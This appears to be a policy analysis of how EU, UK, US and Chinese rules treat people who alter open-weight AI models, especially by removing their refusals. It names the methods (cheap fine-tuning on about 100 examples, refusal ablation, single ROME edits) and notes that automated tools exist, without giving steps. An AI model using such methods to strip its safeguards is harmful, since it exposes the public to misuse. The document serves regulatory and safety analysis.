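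Edits that require little computing fall far below these thresholds. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, so if the size stays the same, only the data matters. If a developer trained a model on 12 trillion words, a modifier would have to train it on more than 4 trillion words to pass the threshold. Fine-tuning away its refusals with 100 examples of 300 words each uses 30,000 words, or one part in 400 million of the original. Refusal ablation and a single ROME edit may involve no further training.

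The threshold is therefore a poor guide to the changes that matter most for safety. The Commission reasonably expects a modification that uses this much computing to change a model significantly, but removing a capable model's refusals could greatly increase the danger it poses while using almost no computing.

A regulator might still try to treat such a change as significant, because the compute figure is only indicative. That would be hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The Commission has also said it may change its approach as the technology develops.

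Another obstacle is that a model counts as put on the market only if it is supplied, for payment or free, in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model may not meet that condition, however much computing the alteration took.

Responsibility may instead fall on the original developer. One of the Commission's reasons for making large-scale modifiers responsible is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the modifiers' changes will affect systemic risk. But a developer can foresee that people will use well-known methods to remove an open-weight model's refusals. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks even if they release the models as open source, so they have a legal as well as a practical reason to measure a model's safety gap before release.

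The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

### Judging a modification by its consequences

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping a compute threshold but adding a check on whether a modification introduces or increases risk. They give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting model, because the organisation would have no duties and the original developer wouldn't be responsible for fine-tuning it hadn't done.

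Their test would suit refusal ablation much better than one based on compute alone. It would also cover people who weaken a model's safety by accident, as sometimes happens when they fine-tune it for harmless purposes. That could burden small businesses, which may not know in advance whether a change will increase risk. Requiring them to run a standard safety test and report the result would be tolerable, but the full duties of a large developer would be excessive for a company that had taught a model to answer questions about its own products.

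Hacker and Holweg also argue that a company should count as a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model, by analogy with the AI Act's existing rule for high-risk systems. This would cover a business that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells access to it under its own brand, however little computing power it used. It wouldn't cover anonymous uploaders, who are harder to find than a business with customers and a bank account.

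Hacker and Holweg argue that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer and may have to pay for harm caused by defects. They want the directive and the AI Act to define a substantial modification the same way, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. But if courts applied the Commission's one-third compute threshold to the directive as well, a person who removed a model's safeguards using little compute could escape both sets of rules.

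### Banning a harmful output

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a supplier breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. Developing the underlying technical capability remains legal.

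This ban has no compute threshold, so a modification that takes little compute can bring a system under it. The regulation also lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, so removing that training is relevant to the ban. But two points remain uncertain for altered open-weight models.

The ban applies to AI systems, which include parts beyond the model, such as an interface. A file of parameters is normally only a model, so an uploader might argue that the ban does not cover it, although the regulation's preamble mentions open-source releases.

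It is also unclear whether the original developer's safeguards must withstand refusal ablation. They have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Typing a jailbreak clearly fits that description. Refusal ablation changes the model's parameters, which sounds like a significant modification, but free software can now do it automatically. Developers will have to plan for ablation if courts judge significance by the effort involved, but may not have to if courts judge it by the change to the model.

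The regulation's ban also doesn't prevent authorised people from red teaming or evaluating a system to check that it complies, where national law provides a defence for handling child abuse material legitimately. Because this protection depends on each country's law, good intentions alone don't protect a tester.

The UK government more explicitly paired a ban with protection for testers. In 2025 it proposed a Crime and Policing Bill that would criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images. The ban on adapting would cover someone who modifies an existing model for this purpose, however little computing they use. But a ban on possession could also deter people from checking whether ordinary models can produce such images. In November 2025 the government therefore proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection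 organisations to run these tests.

A new British offence often takes effect on a date that ministers choose after Parliament has passed the law. An authorisation scheme also needs its own detailed rules, so the offence and the scheme could start at different times. Before starting work, a tester should confirm that the offence is in force, that the scheme is operating and that its authorisation covers the planned test.

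This pairing would be useful for other dangerous outputs. A law against tools for making malware, for example, would need a similar exception for security researchers. It would be harder to write, because malware has legitimate uses in authorised tests, whereas images of child abuse have almost none outside law enforcement and safety testing.

### The United States and China

The US government's order of June 2026 applied to models that Anthropic hosted, so it is no guide to handling altered copies of open models. Whether the AI bills that Congress considered in 2026 would cover people who alter models depends on how the bills define a developer. Someone who alters a frontier model for a few dollars would have no duties under a bill that covers only the companies that train such models. A bill that covers anyone who releases a dangerous model could apply to that person, though enforcement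 would still depend on finding them.

China's main generative AI rules apply to services for the public in China, whether their models are open or closed, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. The rules would cover an operator in China that offered the public a model with its refusals removed, but not someone abroad who downloaded a Chinese model and removed its refusals.

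In October 2026 China proposed export controls on a list of AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The exemption is realistic, since export controls can't withdraw a paper that has already been published. It would cover published methods such as refusal ablation, and models whose parameters are already available. It also gives companies that expect tighter rules a reason to publish early.

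### Signs that a rule only moves the activity

Anyone who introduces a rule needs to record activity beforehand, on other sites as well as the one affected. Suppose a host removes models that people were downloading 100,000 times a month, and monthly downloads of the same models elsewhere rise by 80,000. The rule has prevented at most 20,000 downloads a month, and fewer if some people now get the models through private channels. The rule may still be worthwhile if the people who gave up were mostly unskilled.

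Files with matching hashes on another host are the clearest early sign that models are moving between platforms. Organised archiving before a deadline is also an early sign, because it shows that users intend to upload the models again. If uploaders delete words such as "offensive" from a model's page but leave its parameters unchanged, the rule has changed only how the model is described.

Regulators should watch for two ways that companies may keep supplying models stripped of their safeguards. A company may stop selling such a model in one country and offer the same service from another. It may also stop running the model and give customers the file, which would remove the one party able to monitor abuse. Regulators could then mistake a fall in the number of services for success while private use grew.

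The most important evidence comes from investigations of actual harm. If police and security firms find the same altered models as often a year after the rule took effect as they did before it, the people causing harm have found another supplier.
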